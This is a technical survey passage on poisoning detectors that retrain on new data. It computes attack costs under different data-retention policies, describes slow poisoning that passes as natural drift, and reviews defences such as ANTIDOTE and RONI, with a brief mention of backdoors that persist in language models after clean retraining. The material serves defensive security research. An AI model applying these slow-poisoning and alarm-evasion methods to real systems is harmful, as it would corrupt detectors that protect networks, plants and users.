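*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes an attack on face recognition systems that use deep neural networks and keep every accepted sample. The attacker knew the network and the update policy but not the victim's stored template, and could act only by appearing in front of the camera. The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts. Keeping every sample evidently does little to protect a store that begins with a handful of images.

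Keeping old data does not always make a system harder to poison. It depends on how the system uses the data. One of the classifiers that Lovisotto and colleagues tested compares a new face with the closest stored sample instead of with the mean. For such a classifier, one accepted sample extends the region of acceptable faces by the same amount whether the store holds ten others or ten thousand. Keeping all the data then makes the poison permanent without making the region harder to extend.

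Lovisotto and colleagues also included a scheme that keeps old samples but gives them less weight, so that the newest sample counts about 148 times as much as the oldest. They expected this to speed up poisoning for the same reason a window does, because old samples then do less to keep the template from shifting.

### How long the poison lasts

An operator also needs to know what happens after the attacker stops. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term persistence for the ability of injected data to keep influencing a model through later updates, retraining or attempts at repair. In language models, this influence can fade slowly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that training on clean data only gradually weakened a backdoor, a learned behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. For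 the hypersphere, the update formulas give exact rates of decay. Kloft and Laskov do not work these out, so the calculation that follows is new.

Suppose the attack stops, all later points are clean and average out at the original centre, and the detector accepts every one of them.

If a learner keeps all its data and holds M points when the attack ends, including the attacker's, a fraction M/(M + k) of the displacement remains after k clean points. Halving the displacement therefore takes M clean points, and reducing it to a tenth takes 9M.

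Under average-out, each clean point multiplies the displacement by 1 − 1/n. Whatever its initial size, the displacement halves after about 0.69n clean points and falls to a tenth of that size after about 2.3n.

Under oldest-out, the last poisoned point leaves after exactly n clean points have arrived, and the displacement is then zero. But recovery may start late, because the learner first drops any clean points older than the attack. If the attacker used only 165 points in a window of 1,000, the learner has to replace 835 old clean points with new clean ones before the displacement starts to shrink.

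The next table shows how much of a 0.179-radius displacement remains, starting from a store of 1,000.

| Clean points since the attack ended | Keep-all | Average-out | Oldest-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 71% | 61% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 37% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 14% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 11% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

On average, random-out matches the average-out column, but some poisoned points last much longer. In this example, the last one typically survives between five and six thousand replacements. This has little effect on a mean, but it could affect a model that depends on individual points, such as the nearest-sample face classifier. Nearest-out has no predictable schedule, because a poisoned point leaves only when a new point lands closer to it than to any other point.

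The assumption that the detector accepts all clean points is plausible for a shift this small but fails for a large one. After a shift of two radii, the detector rejects almost all normal traffic. A window that drops one point for each it adds then keeps the poison, because no new points enter to replace it. An operator could instead discard data by calendar age, which would remove the poison on time but might leave the store nearly empty. At intermediate shifts, the detector tends to reject the clean points that would do most to move it back, so recovery is slower than the table suggests.

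### Paying once or paying continually

An attacker usually wants an exploit to work more than once, so the relevant measure is the effort needed to keep it accepted. Under keep-all and average-out, an attacker who moves the centre just far enough for the exploit to be accepted loses access as soon as a few clean points arrive.

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to keep accepting the exploit at 0.179 radii while 10,000 clean points arrive. Under average-out with n = 1,000, the initial attack takes 179 points. After that, each clean point pulls the centre back by 0.179/n radii and each attack point pushes it forward by 1/n, so the attacker has to add 179 points for every 1,000 clean ones. This brings the total to about 1,970 points. The attacker has to keep adding points as long as clean data arrives, or the detector will soon reject the exploit again.

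If the learner keeps all its data and started with 1,000 points, the attacker can instead send about 1,470 points at the beginning and then stop. These move the centre by 0.90 radii, and enough of that shift remains as 10,000 clean points arrive for the detector to keep accepting the exploit. This attack is easier to notice, because a sphere shifted by nearly a radius will reject some normal traffic. But it ends before most of the clean data arrive, so the operator has no later attack points to catch.

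If all data are kept, an attacker can add poisoned data once and have a lasting influence on the model. This takes a lot of poisoned data only if the target is distant or the store is already large. An attacker needs less poisoned data when only a recent window is kept, but has to keep adding more as the old data are dropped.

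## Allowing for genuine change in the data

A short window makes poisoning easy, but drift limits how long an operator can keep old data. As normal data drift, the centre of a hypersphere detector lags behind them, and if it lags far enough, the detector starts to reject normal traffic.

### How far behind the detector falls

The lag follows from the update rules that Kloft and Laskov analysed, though the calculation here is new. Suppose there is no attack, the normal data move v radii in a fixed direction with every new point, and the detector accepts every point.

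Under oldest-out, the points in a window of n are about n/2 points old on average, so the centre is where the data were n/2 points ago. The lag is about

vn/2

and stays there however long the drift continues. Under average-out, the stored weight is twice as old on average and the lag settles at about vn.

A keep-all learner averages over its whole history. If it starts with N points from before the drift, its lag after t new points is

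vt(2N + t) / (2(N + t)),

which gets close to vt/2 once the new points greatly outnumber the old ones. This lag never settles. The table shows what happens when v = 0.0002 and each detector starts with 1,000 points.

| New points | Distance the data have moved | Lag, oldest-out | Lag, average-out | Lag, keep-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
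| 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.09 |

The keep-all column understates the lag, because a detector that far behind no longer accepts every point. In data with many dimensions, most of a point's scatter is at right angles to the drift, so a point r radii from the true centre is about √(r² + lag²) radii from the detector's centre. If a typical normal point has r = 0.9, a lag of 0.1 hardly matters, but a lag of 0.44 puts the point on the boundary. The keep-all detector reaches that lag after about 3,600 new points and by then rejects roughly half of normal traffic. The rejected points tend to be the ones furthest ahead in the direction of the drift, so the detector then falls behind faster than the formula predicts.

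### What keeping up costs in security

An operator who can tolerate a lag of ℓ radii can use an oldest-out window of at most

n = 2ℓ/v

points. An attacker who supplies all the new data needs at most nD points to move a windowed detector by D radii, so the attack costs at most 2ℓD/v points. If the data drift twice as fast, poisoning costs half as much.

The next table gives the number of attack points for a tolerated lag of 0.1 radii. The farthest exploit in Kloft and Laskov's web traffic required the smaller displacement, 0.179 radii.

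| Drift per point, in radii | Longest window | Attack points for 0.179 radii | Attack points for 1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 10,000 | 1,647 | 6,932 |
| 0.0002 | 1,000 | 165 | 694 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 17 | 70 |

In a long attack the centre moves 2/n radii per point, which equals v/ℓ. With a tolerated lag ℓ of 0.1 radii, the attacker can therefore move the centre ten times as fast as the genuine drift the detector was set up to follow. The attack has the same effect as very fast drift, because attack points arrive a full radius ahead of the centre and genuine data arrive only 0.1 radii ahead.

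Comparing detectors at equal lag also changes which point is better to drop. With windows of the same length, oldest-out is easier to poison than average-out. But average-out lags twice as far behind, so it needs a window half as long to keep up equally well. In the example, at 0.179 radii, poisoning average-out with 500 points takes 90 attack points, whereas poisoning oldest-out with 1,000 points takes 165. For distant targets, the two require nearly the same number of attack points.

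Keeping all the data doesn't avoid this problem. The keep-all detector in the example falls more than 0.1 radii behind after about 620 new points. Starting with 100,000 clean points would make it far harder to poison, but it would then fall 0.1 radii behind after only 500 new points.

### Window length in learning theory

The hypersphere calculation leaves out another drawback of short windows. A model trained on few points is less accurate even when the data isn't changing. Work in learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, has addressed both drawbacks together since Helmbold and Long's work in the early 1990s.

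Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, set out the standard result. Let d be the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, a measure of its flexibility (the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way). Let Δ be the most that the probability of any event can change between one data point and the next. Training on the latest n points then brings a statistical error of order √(d/n), which shrinks as the window grows, and a drift error of order nΔ, which grows with it. The two balance at about

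n = (d/Δ²)^(1/3),

where the error is of order (dΔ)^(1/3). Leaving out constants, d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001 give a window of 1,000 points, with each source of error at about 0.1.

No method can do better in general, but some kinds of drift are less harmful than Δ suggests. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) replaces Δ with discrepancy, which measures only the changes that affect the losses of the models under consideration. Even large changes in the data don't require a shorter window if they leave those losses unaffected.

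*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) treats an easier case, in which some classifier in the family is exactly right at every moment and only the correct labelling changes. Up to logarithmic factors, the best window is about √(d/Δ) and the error about √(dΔ). With the same numbers, the window is roughly 316 points and the error is 0.03. The paper also describes a lower bound by Helmbold and Long, which shows that for common families such as linear separators, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε if the labelling drifts faster than a rate of order ε²/d.

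When drift speeds up tenfold, the best window shrinks by a factor of 4.6 in the general case and 3.2 in the easier case. The hypersphere's window shrinks by a factor of ten because its calculation held the lag fixed, whereas these formulas let the error rise. If the effort an attack takes is proportional to the window, as it is for the hypersphere, an operator can regain some resistance by accepting a less accurate model.

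All these formulas require the operator to know the rate of drift, which is rarely possible. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does not need it. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the newest point and repeatedly doubles it. At each step, it finds the classifier whose error rate differs most between the latest n points and the latest 2n. If that difference is no more than roughly what chance would produce, the algorithm doubles the window again; otherwise it stops. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would give, and when the data are not changing, the algorithm uses nearly all of them. Hanneke and colleagues reach a similar guarantee by choosing the longest window on which a single classifier makes few mistakes over every recent stretch.

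Neither paper considers an attacker, and their guarantees apply to whatever process currently produces the data, including any poisoning. An attacker can also shorten an adaptive window by injecting an abrupt change, which can make the algorithm discard its history. The shorter window then takes less poisoned data to corrupt. An operator who uses one of these methods in a hostile setting should probably set a minimum window length and accept that the model will sometimes lag behind genuine changes.

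### Retraining when the data seem to change

Operators can also keep the window unchanged and retrain only when a drift detector, a statistical test for change, raises an alarm. Berruz Chungata and colleagues found that, on malware families, this worked nearly as well as constant retraining. *When to Retrain* (2026) reports less favourable results on synthetic data. Under gradual drift, models retrained on a fixed schedule averaged 0.712 accuracy after the drift, compared with 0.552 for those retrained when ADWIN, a common drift detector, raised an alarm, and 0.501 for those not retrained. Under abrupt drift, the figures were 0.703, 0.614 and 0.489. Retraining on alarms did better than the fixed schedule only when old patterns recurred (0.578 against 0.560), and that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

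A fixed schedule also prevents an attacker from bringing the next retraining forward. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe how injected data can set off a false alarm when no real change is happening, so that the model adapts to the attacker's data. During a real change, poison that contradicts the new pattern can slow or cancel the adaptation. Even when experts recognise the fake samples, they have spent time on them that they needed for the genuine new ones.

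Attackers can also try to evade drift detection. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, construct data streams with real changes that widely used tests miss. This weakness comes from how the tests look for change, so it adds to the usual problems of noise and small samples.

### Attempts to separate attacks from drift

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) lists three characteristics of drift caused by an attacker: it changes only the malicious class, it depends on the model in use, and it lowers that model's performance. This description fits malware authors who rewrite their programs to get past a scanner, but it fits poisoning less well, since a poisoner can also submit harmless files to change what the model treats as harmless.

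Korycki and Krawczyk try to tell valid drift from attacks by differences in the data stream itself. They expect valid drift to become steadily more common, and attacks to be occasional and make up a small part of the data. They divide attacks into isolated corrupted examples, which disturb adaptation but should not cause a false alarm, and groups of examples that form a coherent false pattern, which can cause one.

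Their drift detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the data it receives. When the reconstruction error follows a new trend from one batch to the next, the detector signals drift. To make the detector harder to poison, they add a training method that limits the influence of extreme examples and a filter that switches off inputs that look like noise.

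They tested it on twelve streams of between one million and 9.6 million examples, half of them synthetic. In one experiment they gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples, and in another they inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. Their detector ranked first on every stream in both experiments, ahead of five standard ones. With the standard detectors, the classifier's accuracy often fell close to guessing as the share of wrong labels rose. (The paper defines its robustness score as a loss but treats higher values as better, so the ranking, which the accuracy curves support, is safer to use than the scores.)

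All six detectors scored lower against the false patterns, although these made up at most about 2.5% of any stream. An attacker therefore gains more from consistent examples than from numerous ones. But the experiments included no attack designed against the robust detector, and the attacks they did include fitted its assumptions. If a patient attacker made poisoned data steadily more common, the change would look like valid drift by Korycki and Krawczyk's own criterion.

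Information beyond the data points themselves can help distinguish natural drift from an attack. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested two detectors on two networks, XBlock and Reddit, while the properties of 200 nodes changed over 50 steps. The detector that ignored each node's context raised a false alarm on natural drift, after 15 steps on one network and 23 on the other, and missed all four kinds of attack. The one that used context raised no alarm on natural drift and detected every attack. At least two of the attacks were present in full from the first step, so the result is weaker evidence about gradual attacks.

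### Malware detectors built to handle drift

Some malware detectors pair a classifier with a drift detector, which picks out unfamiliar files for analysts to check. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested whether an attacker could defeat both at once. To succeed, a malicious file had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the month's 500 most unfamiliar files.

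The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and used it to build stand-in models. The poison consisted of harmless files carrying a chosen trigger, so an analyst would be right to label them harmless. On the Windows data, which had about 22,000 original files, 100 poisoned files got 87% to 100% of malware carrying the trigger past the classifier on its own, depending on the stand-in model. On the Android data, 500 poisoned files got more than 99% past it.

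The drift detector made the results less predictable, and adding more poison sometimes lowered the attacker's success. CADE, one of the two systems tested, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. CADE measures how far a file's compressed version is from the average harmless one. To reconstruct many similar poisoned files, the autoencoder has to keep their compressed versions apart, which pushes them away from the average because there is little room near it. In one setting, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased the distance between triggered samples and the average from 1.15 to 2.33. In a larger autoencoder the distance fell slightly, so an operator cannot count on this effect.

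Yang and colleagues added only poisoned files at retraining, so their results don't show how much a normal supply of new files would have diluted the attack. Their operator also retrained on the most unfamiliar files, which is the reverse of bootstrap retraining, but an attacker who knows this rule can choose files that satisfy it too.

Another way to cope with drift is to adapt the model's internal features so that it represents old and new malware similarly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* examines AdvDA, a detector that does this each month with 500 new labelled samples. The test data drifted considerably. From July to December 2024, 35% to 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

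The attacks in this study came after training and did not poison the data. One altered the detector's numerical input directly, with full knowledge of the model, and succeeded every time. The other rewrote real program files without breaking them and succeeded 13% of the time. Training on altered samples cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and about 5%, but a detector hardened against the file-rewriting attack still failed every time against the numerical one. Hardening it with altered copies of the old malware as well brought only a small further gain, lowered the detection of ordinary malware by 32 to 44 percentage points, and lengthened each monthly update from about 14 minutes to more than 18 hours.

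A detector that follows drift well can therefore still be easy to fool. Evasion can also lead to poisoning later if the operator stores the missed malware under the model's own "harmless" label.

### Poison that moves at the pace of drift

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, describe an attacker who has taken over some of an industrial plant's sensors. The attacker changes the readings slowly, in a direction that raises no alarm, so the plant's intrusion detector records them as normal and later trains on them. Kuppa and Le-Khac propose a drift detector that compares new data with both individual past samples and each class as a whole, and they report that it withstands drift caused by an attacker.

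In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured how slowly an error must grow to escape detection in simulated robots. A neural network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and an alarm sounded when the predictions became unusually poor. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings and increased it by a fixed amount at each of the remaining 700 steps. With each of three types of alarm, the alarm soon sounded if the rate of increase was above a sharp threshold, but slower drift passed as ordinary variation. The threshold depended on the robot and on the alarm's settings, and the settings alone could change it by a factor of about ten. Larger prediction networks made almost no difference.

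At one intermediate rate of drift, a one-legged robot fell over after 25 steps on average, before any alarm sounded. Hong also found that no alarm detected an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle. The set-up partly explains why cyclical errors were harder to detect than steadily growing ones, because with the same setting, the growing error reached 700 times the cyclical error's peak by the end of a run.

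Hong's prediction network stayed fixed, so a slow error built up against a constant reference and might have set off the alarm in a longer run. A detector that retrains is more exposed because its reference moves too. Under steady drift, the gap between the new data and a window that drops its oldest data stays at vn/2. An operator has to set the alarm above that level, or genuine drift will trigger it constantly. Poison that stays within the same gap can then move the model any distance without triggering the alarm.

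Staying that close slows the attacker down. In the example with a window of 1,000 and a lag of 0.1 radii, an attacker who places every point 0.1 radii ahead of the centre needs about 1,040 points to move it 0.179 radii and about 5,200 to move it a full radius. At full speed, the attacker needs 165 and 694 points. Moving at the pace of drift therefore takes six or seven times as many points, which will not deter an attacker who can wait. Comparing the model with a trusted old copy would show the total movement, but not whether it came from an attack or from genuine change.

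Suppose normal traffic has shifted by 0.1 radii on one server. On a second server it has not shifted, but an attacker is sending requests that are 0.1 radii off. If the two servers receive identical requests, any rule that uses only the requests must treat both servers the same way. To tell the two cases apart, the operator needs other information, such as who sent the requests or what the requests did.

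### A proof of the limit for continual learning

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, usually without going back to the earlier ones. They study methods that choose the new parameters w by minimising

(average loss on the current task) + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²,

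where wₜ₋₁ are the previous parameters. The second term, the regulariser, penalises movement, and the operator can make movement more costly in some directions than in others.

The regulariser has the same role as mass in the hypersphere. In linear regression, one standard choice of regulariser raises the penalty with every task, which gives the same result as fitting a lightly penalised regression to all the data so far. A model can therefore behave like a keep-all learner without storing any old data.

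Hu and Duan consider an attacker who sees the current model and dataset and can alter some of the tasks. They ask whether the model's error still approaches the best possible as the number of tasks, T, grows.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Effect on the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Grows more slowly than T | Shifts the average | No guarantee |
| A fixed share | Grows at least as fast as T | Shift or pure noise | No guarantee |
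| A fixed number | Grows at least as fast as T | Shift or pure noise | Error goes to zero with a suitable defence |
| A fixed share | Grows more slowly than T | Pure noise | Error goes to zero |

The first row describes patient poisoning. Hu and Duan prove that for some problems, no regulariser can guarantee success, because the poisoned tasks look statistically like legitimate changes. A weak regulariser lets the model learn the poisoned tasks, and one strong enough to prevent this also stops the model from learning what it should. This holds even when the real data never change, and genuine drift can only make the problem harder. The theorem covers only regularisation and does not rule out defences that use outside information.

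Regularisation helps against noise that averages to zero. A clever attacker adds noise in the directions where the model is most sensitive, and the best defence raises the regularisation penalty in those directions.

When only a few tasks are poisoned, the operator can try to reject them. A large jump in the parameters can occur either because a poisoned task has corrupted a good model or because a clean task is correcting a corrupted one. Hu and Duan's test compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything earlier. If the result is unusually large, the operator discards both updates and returns to the model before them. For linear regression with poisoned labels, the error is then at most of order K²/T when K of the T tasks are poisoned, for a fixed probability that the test fails.

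They tried this on two collections of images, each split into 100 tasks, 10 of them poisoned. The test caught every attack, and accuracy on one collection stayed close to its level without poisoning. Accuracy alone had given little sign that anything was wrong. But the guarantee assumes that the same true relationship holds in every task. If that relationship changed abruptly, the test could discard the updates the model needed.

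A guarantee for large T also does little to help an operator whose model is failing now. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that an attacker can do serious harm by poisoning a single task with ordinary image corruptions, such as blur or noise, without knowing the model or the other tasks. The models they attacked, which stored no old examples, became worse at earlier tasks and at learning new ones.

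Storing some old examples can improve or worsen the result. In Hu and Duan's experiments, a method that retrained on both new data and saved examples withstood occasional shifts better than a standard regulariser, because the saved examples were clean and kept the model stable. Under frequent noise, it did considerably worse. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that if a saved example is mislabelled, the model trains on it again at every later update, and the damage accumulates.

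## Deciding which new data may enter the training set

A poisoned example can keep influencing a model only if it gets into the store, so the admission rule is the operator's first chance to stop it. The rule that takes the least work is to use the current model's classification of each new example, as in bootstrap retraining. Other checks do not depend on that classification, but they take more work and each misses some kinds of attack.

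### Using the model's own verdict

Using the hypersphere detector's own classifications to filter new data prevents sudden large shifts but not a long series of small ones. It also lets an attacker who knows the model, as Kloft and Laskov assume, work out in advance which points will enter the training set.

The same rule can keep out the data that would repair the model. Suppose an attacker has moved the centre by two radii, from c₀ to c. A normal point x strictly inside the old sphere is less than R from c₀, so

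‖x − c‖ ≥ ‖c − c₀‖ − ‖x − c₀‖ > 2R − R = R,

and the detector rejects it. This is true of every point strictly inside the old sphere, so no amount of clean data from there can move the centre back. The operator has to override the rule, for instance by restoring an old model.

In data with many dimensions, the detector locks out most normal points long before the shift reaches two radii. Suppose the data have 100 dimensions and a typical normal point lies 0.9 radii from the true centre, in a random direction. A new calculation gives the share of such points that the detector still accepts:

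| Shift of the centre, in radii | Typical normal points accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.4 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 6% |
| 0.7 | Under 1% |

After a large shift, the normal points that still get in mostly lie towards the attacker's target, so they pull the centre back less than an average normal point would. A shift of 0.6 radii is therefore much harder to repair than one of 0.3.

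If the detector starts rejecting normal data, the operator can at least notice the rise in false alarms and stop updates. But the web exploits that Kloft and Laskov tested needed shifts of no more than 0.179 radii, at which this detector would still accept almost all normal points. An attacker with a target that close may not cause a noticeable rise in false alarms.

### Poisoning a network monitor week by week

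Nelson tested this kind of self-filtering on a more realistic system, the backbone traffic monitor that Huang and colleagues also describe. The monitor is designed to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the traffic data vary most. On Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes, four directions accounted for most of the variation in traffic across the links. The monitor treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of a measurement falls outside them.

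Before flooding a route, the attacker sends varying amounts of extra traffic along it. This makes the route's traffic more variable, so PCA shifts the directions it treats as normal towards the route. A later flood along the same route then has a smaller component outside those directions and is less likely to trigger an alarm.

In this experiment, the operator retrained the monitor at the start of each week on only the previous week's traffic, after removing every five-minute interval that the monitor had flagged. By the third week, the training data no longer included poison from the first week, but that poison still had an effect because it had weakened the monitor that filtered the second week's traffic.

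Nelson simulated the traffic for these tests with a model fitted to six months of records from Abilene. The real traffic changed so much from week to week that the monitor often performed poorly even without an attack. The simulated traffic had regular cycles but no lasting drift, which made the monitor's task easier.

The attacker increased the average traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. Without poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of floods.

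| Weekly growth | Floods missed | Poisoned traffic removed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises over many weeks | About 5% every week |
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | About 5% every week |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | About 5% every week |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | More at first, about 5% after a month |

The monitor hindered even the fastest attack only in the first few weeks. After that, it was too distorted to recognise most of the poison.

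An attacker with only one week to poison the data would have to raise traffic by about 18% to make the monitor miss half of all floods. Growth of 5% a week adds up to about 16% after three weeks, so spreading the attack out saves little traffic. The advantage of spreading it out is that each week's traffic stays close to the previous week's.

Nelson's experiment shows that discarding old data does not remove the effects of poisoning when the old model selects the new data. Nelson did not try the same attacks against a monitor with a longer history, so the experiment can't show how much the older data would have helped.

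### Replacing averages with medians

Nelson's remedy kept the admission rule but replaced the model used to apply it, ordinary PCA, with ANTIDOTE. Ordinary PCA measures spread by variance, which squares each deviation, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the standard deviation is about 44 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 100 to 1,000 raises the standard deviation to about 446 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. An attacker would have to control about half the data to push the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far.

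ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a kind of median and uses medians to set its alarm threshold. It performed almost as well as ordinary PCA without poisoning, and with one week of poisoning it missed about half as many floods as PCA did at any given level of added traffic.

In the fast attacks, where traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE missed more floods for the first few weeks and then fewer. As the poisoned traffic became more extreme, ANTIDOTE removed more of it, so the next version trained on cleaner data. With ordinary PCA, the feedback from one version to the next had helped the attacker.

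The slow attacks did slightly better. At 1% and 2% a week, ANTIDOTE consistently removed about 9% of the poison. The share of floods it missed kept rising but was still below 20% after ten weeks. By then, ordinary PCA was missing more than half of the floods at 2%.

These attacks were designed to defeat ordinary PCA. In the one-week tests, the attack that worked best against PCA worked worst against ANTIDOTE, so the comparison probably overstates ANTIDOTE's advantage. Nelson does not settle how well an attack designed for ANTIDOTE would work.

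### False readings in a water plant

An attacker's traffic on a backbone network mixes with everyone else's. But in an industrial plant, one sensor may supply every reading of a water level, so an attacker who takes it over controls all the new data about that level.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) tested such an attack on recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The detector was an autoencoder that learned to reconstruct sequences of sensor readings. It raised an alarm when the reconstruction error stayed above a threshold throughout a short period. The attacker could falsify the readings of one water-level sensor, and both the plant's controller and the detector received the false values. A falsely low reading, for example, can make the controller keep filling a tank until it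 overflows.

Only data that raised no alarm could enter the training set. At each retraining, the researchers combined the new poisoned data with the last part of the original training data. This resembles a window more than a keep-all policy, since each update left out most of the clean history.

The researchers chose seven attacks from the SWaT recordings. The recordings didn't include the true water levels during the attacks, so the researchers applied the same manipulations to normal data. A poisoning attempt succeeded only if the detector accepted the poison, then missed the final attack, and still raised no false alarms on clean data.

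Two methods of generating poison were each tested with seven attacks on four detectors, which examined sequences of different lengths. The simpler method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and detector, and the more elaborate one in 20. Every attack succeeded against at least one detector. The successful attempts used between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences, each long enough to cover at least one full cycle of the signal.

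These success rates are for a very capable attacker who knew the detector's parameters and when the operator would retrain it. The experiments also included little ordinary new data to dilute the poison. Kravchik and colleagues ran all the experiments on recorded data, and their methods were too slow to generate poison in real time. They add that an attacker often needs more poisoned data than there was training data, which leaves time for a human operator to notice the attack or for normal changes in the plant to undo it.

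### Making the plant's detector harder to poison

Lowering the alarm threshold was one effective defence. At the default threshold of 0.2, the two attacks that changed the reading gradually needed only one or two poisoned sequences. At 0.1, they generally needed more, and one of them failed against most of the detectors. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT data.

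The same threshold determines which data enter the training set, so lowering it also makes the admission rule stricter. The SWaT data cover only eleven days, and a threshold that works for them may be too strict over a longer period. Kravchik and colleagues cite two sets of recordings made at the same plant at different times. Normal behaviour had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the old data was useless on the new. A very strict detector could keep data that reflect such changes out of the training set.

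Longer sequences also made poisoning harder, because the attacker had to make more readings consistent with one another. The average F1 score for detecting all the attacks in the recordings fell only slightly, from 84.6 out of 100 with single readings to between 82.4 and 83.1 with sequences of 10 to 40.

The researchers also ran two detectors side by side and let either one raise an alarm. They tested this defence only on artificial signals. For the larger of two attacks, it took 8 poisoned sequences to defeat a detector using sequences of length 2, 5 to defeat one using sequences of length 22, and 62 to defeat both at once. For the smaller attack, the numbers were 5, 3 and 12. Poison that works against one detector can evidently work poorly against another, even when both train on the same data.

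Two of the same researchers were more optimistic in an earlier paper, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), where they concluded that such detectors are hard to manipulate. They got only four of ten SWaT attacks past the detector, and only after making the attacks smaller. One of the four needed no poison because the reduced attack was already too small to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold blocked that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model blocked the other three.

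The extra sensors gave less protection than they had seemed to. For two of the attacks, the detectors in the 2021 paper used the same four signals that had prevented poisoning in 2020, but the poisoning succeeded. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier paper used the recorded attacks, in which the false readings were often far outside the normal range. Still, an operator should be wary of treating a failed poisoning attempt as evidence that no attempt can succeed.

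### Testing what a message does before admitting it

SpamBayes can train on mail labeled by users instead of relying on its own classifications. But correct labels did not stop Nelson from disabling it with messages full of ordinary words. Those messages were unsolicited, so users who marked them as spam were right.

The damage depended on which words the attacker used. When attack messages made up about 1% of the training mail, the filter failed to recognise 18% of legitimate messages if the attacker used an English dictionary, 37% with 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, and 96% in a simulation with every possible word. These failures include messages that the filter marked "unsure", since users would have to search through those as well.

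When the dictionary attack made up 2% of the training messages, its messages were so long that they contained seven times as many words as all the mail already stored. Counting messages therefore greatly understates the attacker's contribution. Excluding very long messages would help, but an attacker could spread the same words over more messages.

Nelson's defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests how each message would affect the filter before admitting it. Udam Saini had studied a preliminary version in a master's thesis. In Nelson's test, RONI worked as follows:

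1. From an initial set of about 1,000 messages, take three random training sets of 100 messages and three quiz sets of 100 messages with known labels.
2. On each training set, train one filter without the new message and another with it.
3. Compare how many legitimate messages and how many spam messages each filter classifies correctly on the quiz set.
4. Reject the new message if either number falls by an unusually large amount on average. The cut-off is three standard deviations below the median change caused by 50 other messages from the initial set.

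The small training sets make harmful messages easier to spot because each message has a much larger effect than it would in the full filter. One message among 100 carries about a hundred times as much weight as one among 10,000.

RONI rejected every dictionary message, and the filter then performed as well as it did without an attack. It also rejected 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. With no attack, using RONI lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from about 97% to 95% but raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Training on some ordinary spam apparently makes the filter less accurate.

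RONI was much less effective against an attack aimed at one future message. For example, a company that wants a competitor's bid to end up in the customer's spam folder can send spam containing the bid's words, if it can guess many of them. RONI caught only 7% of such attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, the filter misclassified 79% of the targeted messages. The quiz sets were unlikely to contain anything resembling the target, so most of the attack messages did no visible damage there.

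RONI would probably do little to protect the hypersphere detector. An attack point on the edge of the sphere moves the mean of 100 other points by about a hundredth of the radius, as does a genuine point there. Neither does much to change how the detector classifies a quiz set of normal data. An operator could add known intrusions to the quiz set, but this would help only against attackers whose targets resemble those intrusions.

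RONI also requires a lot of computation, since this version trains three extra filters for every new message. It can slow down legitimate learning. Nelson notes that when a new type of spam looks more like normal mail than like earlier spam, RONI may reject correctly labelled examples of it. The initial messages have to be trustworthy, because if they already contain poison, the comparison starts from a damaged filter.

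### Comparing models from different periods

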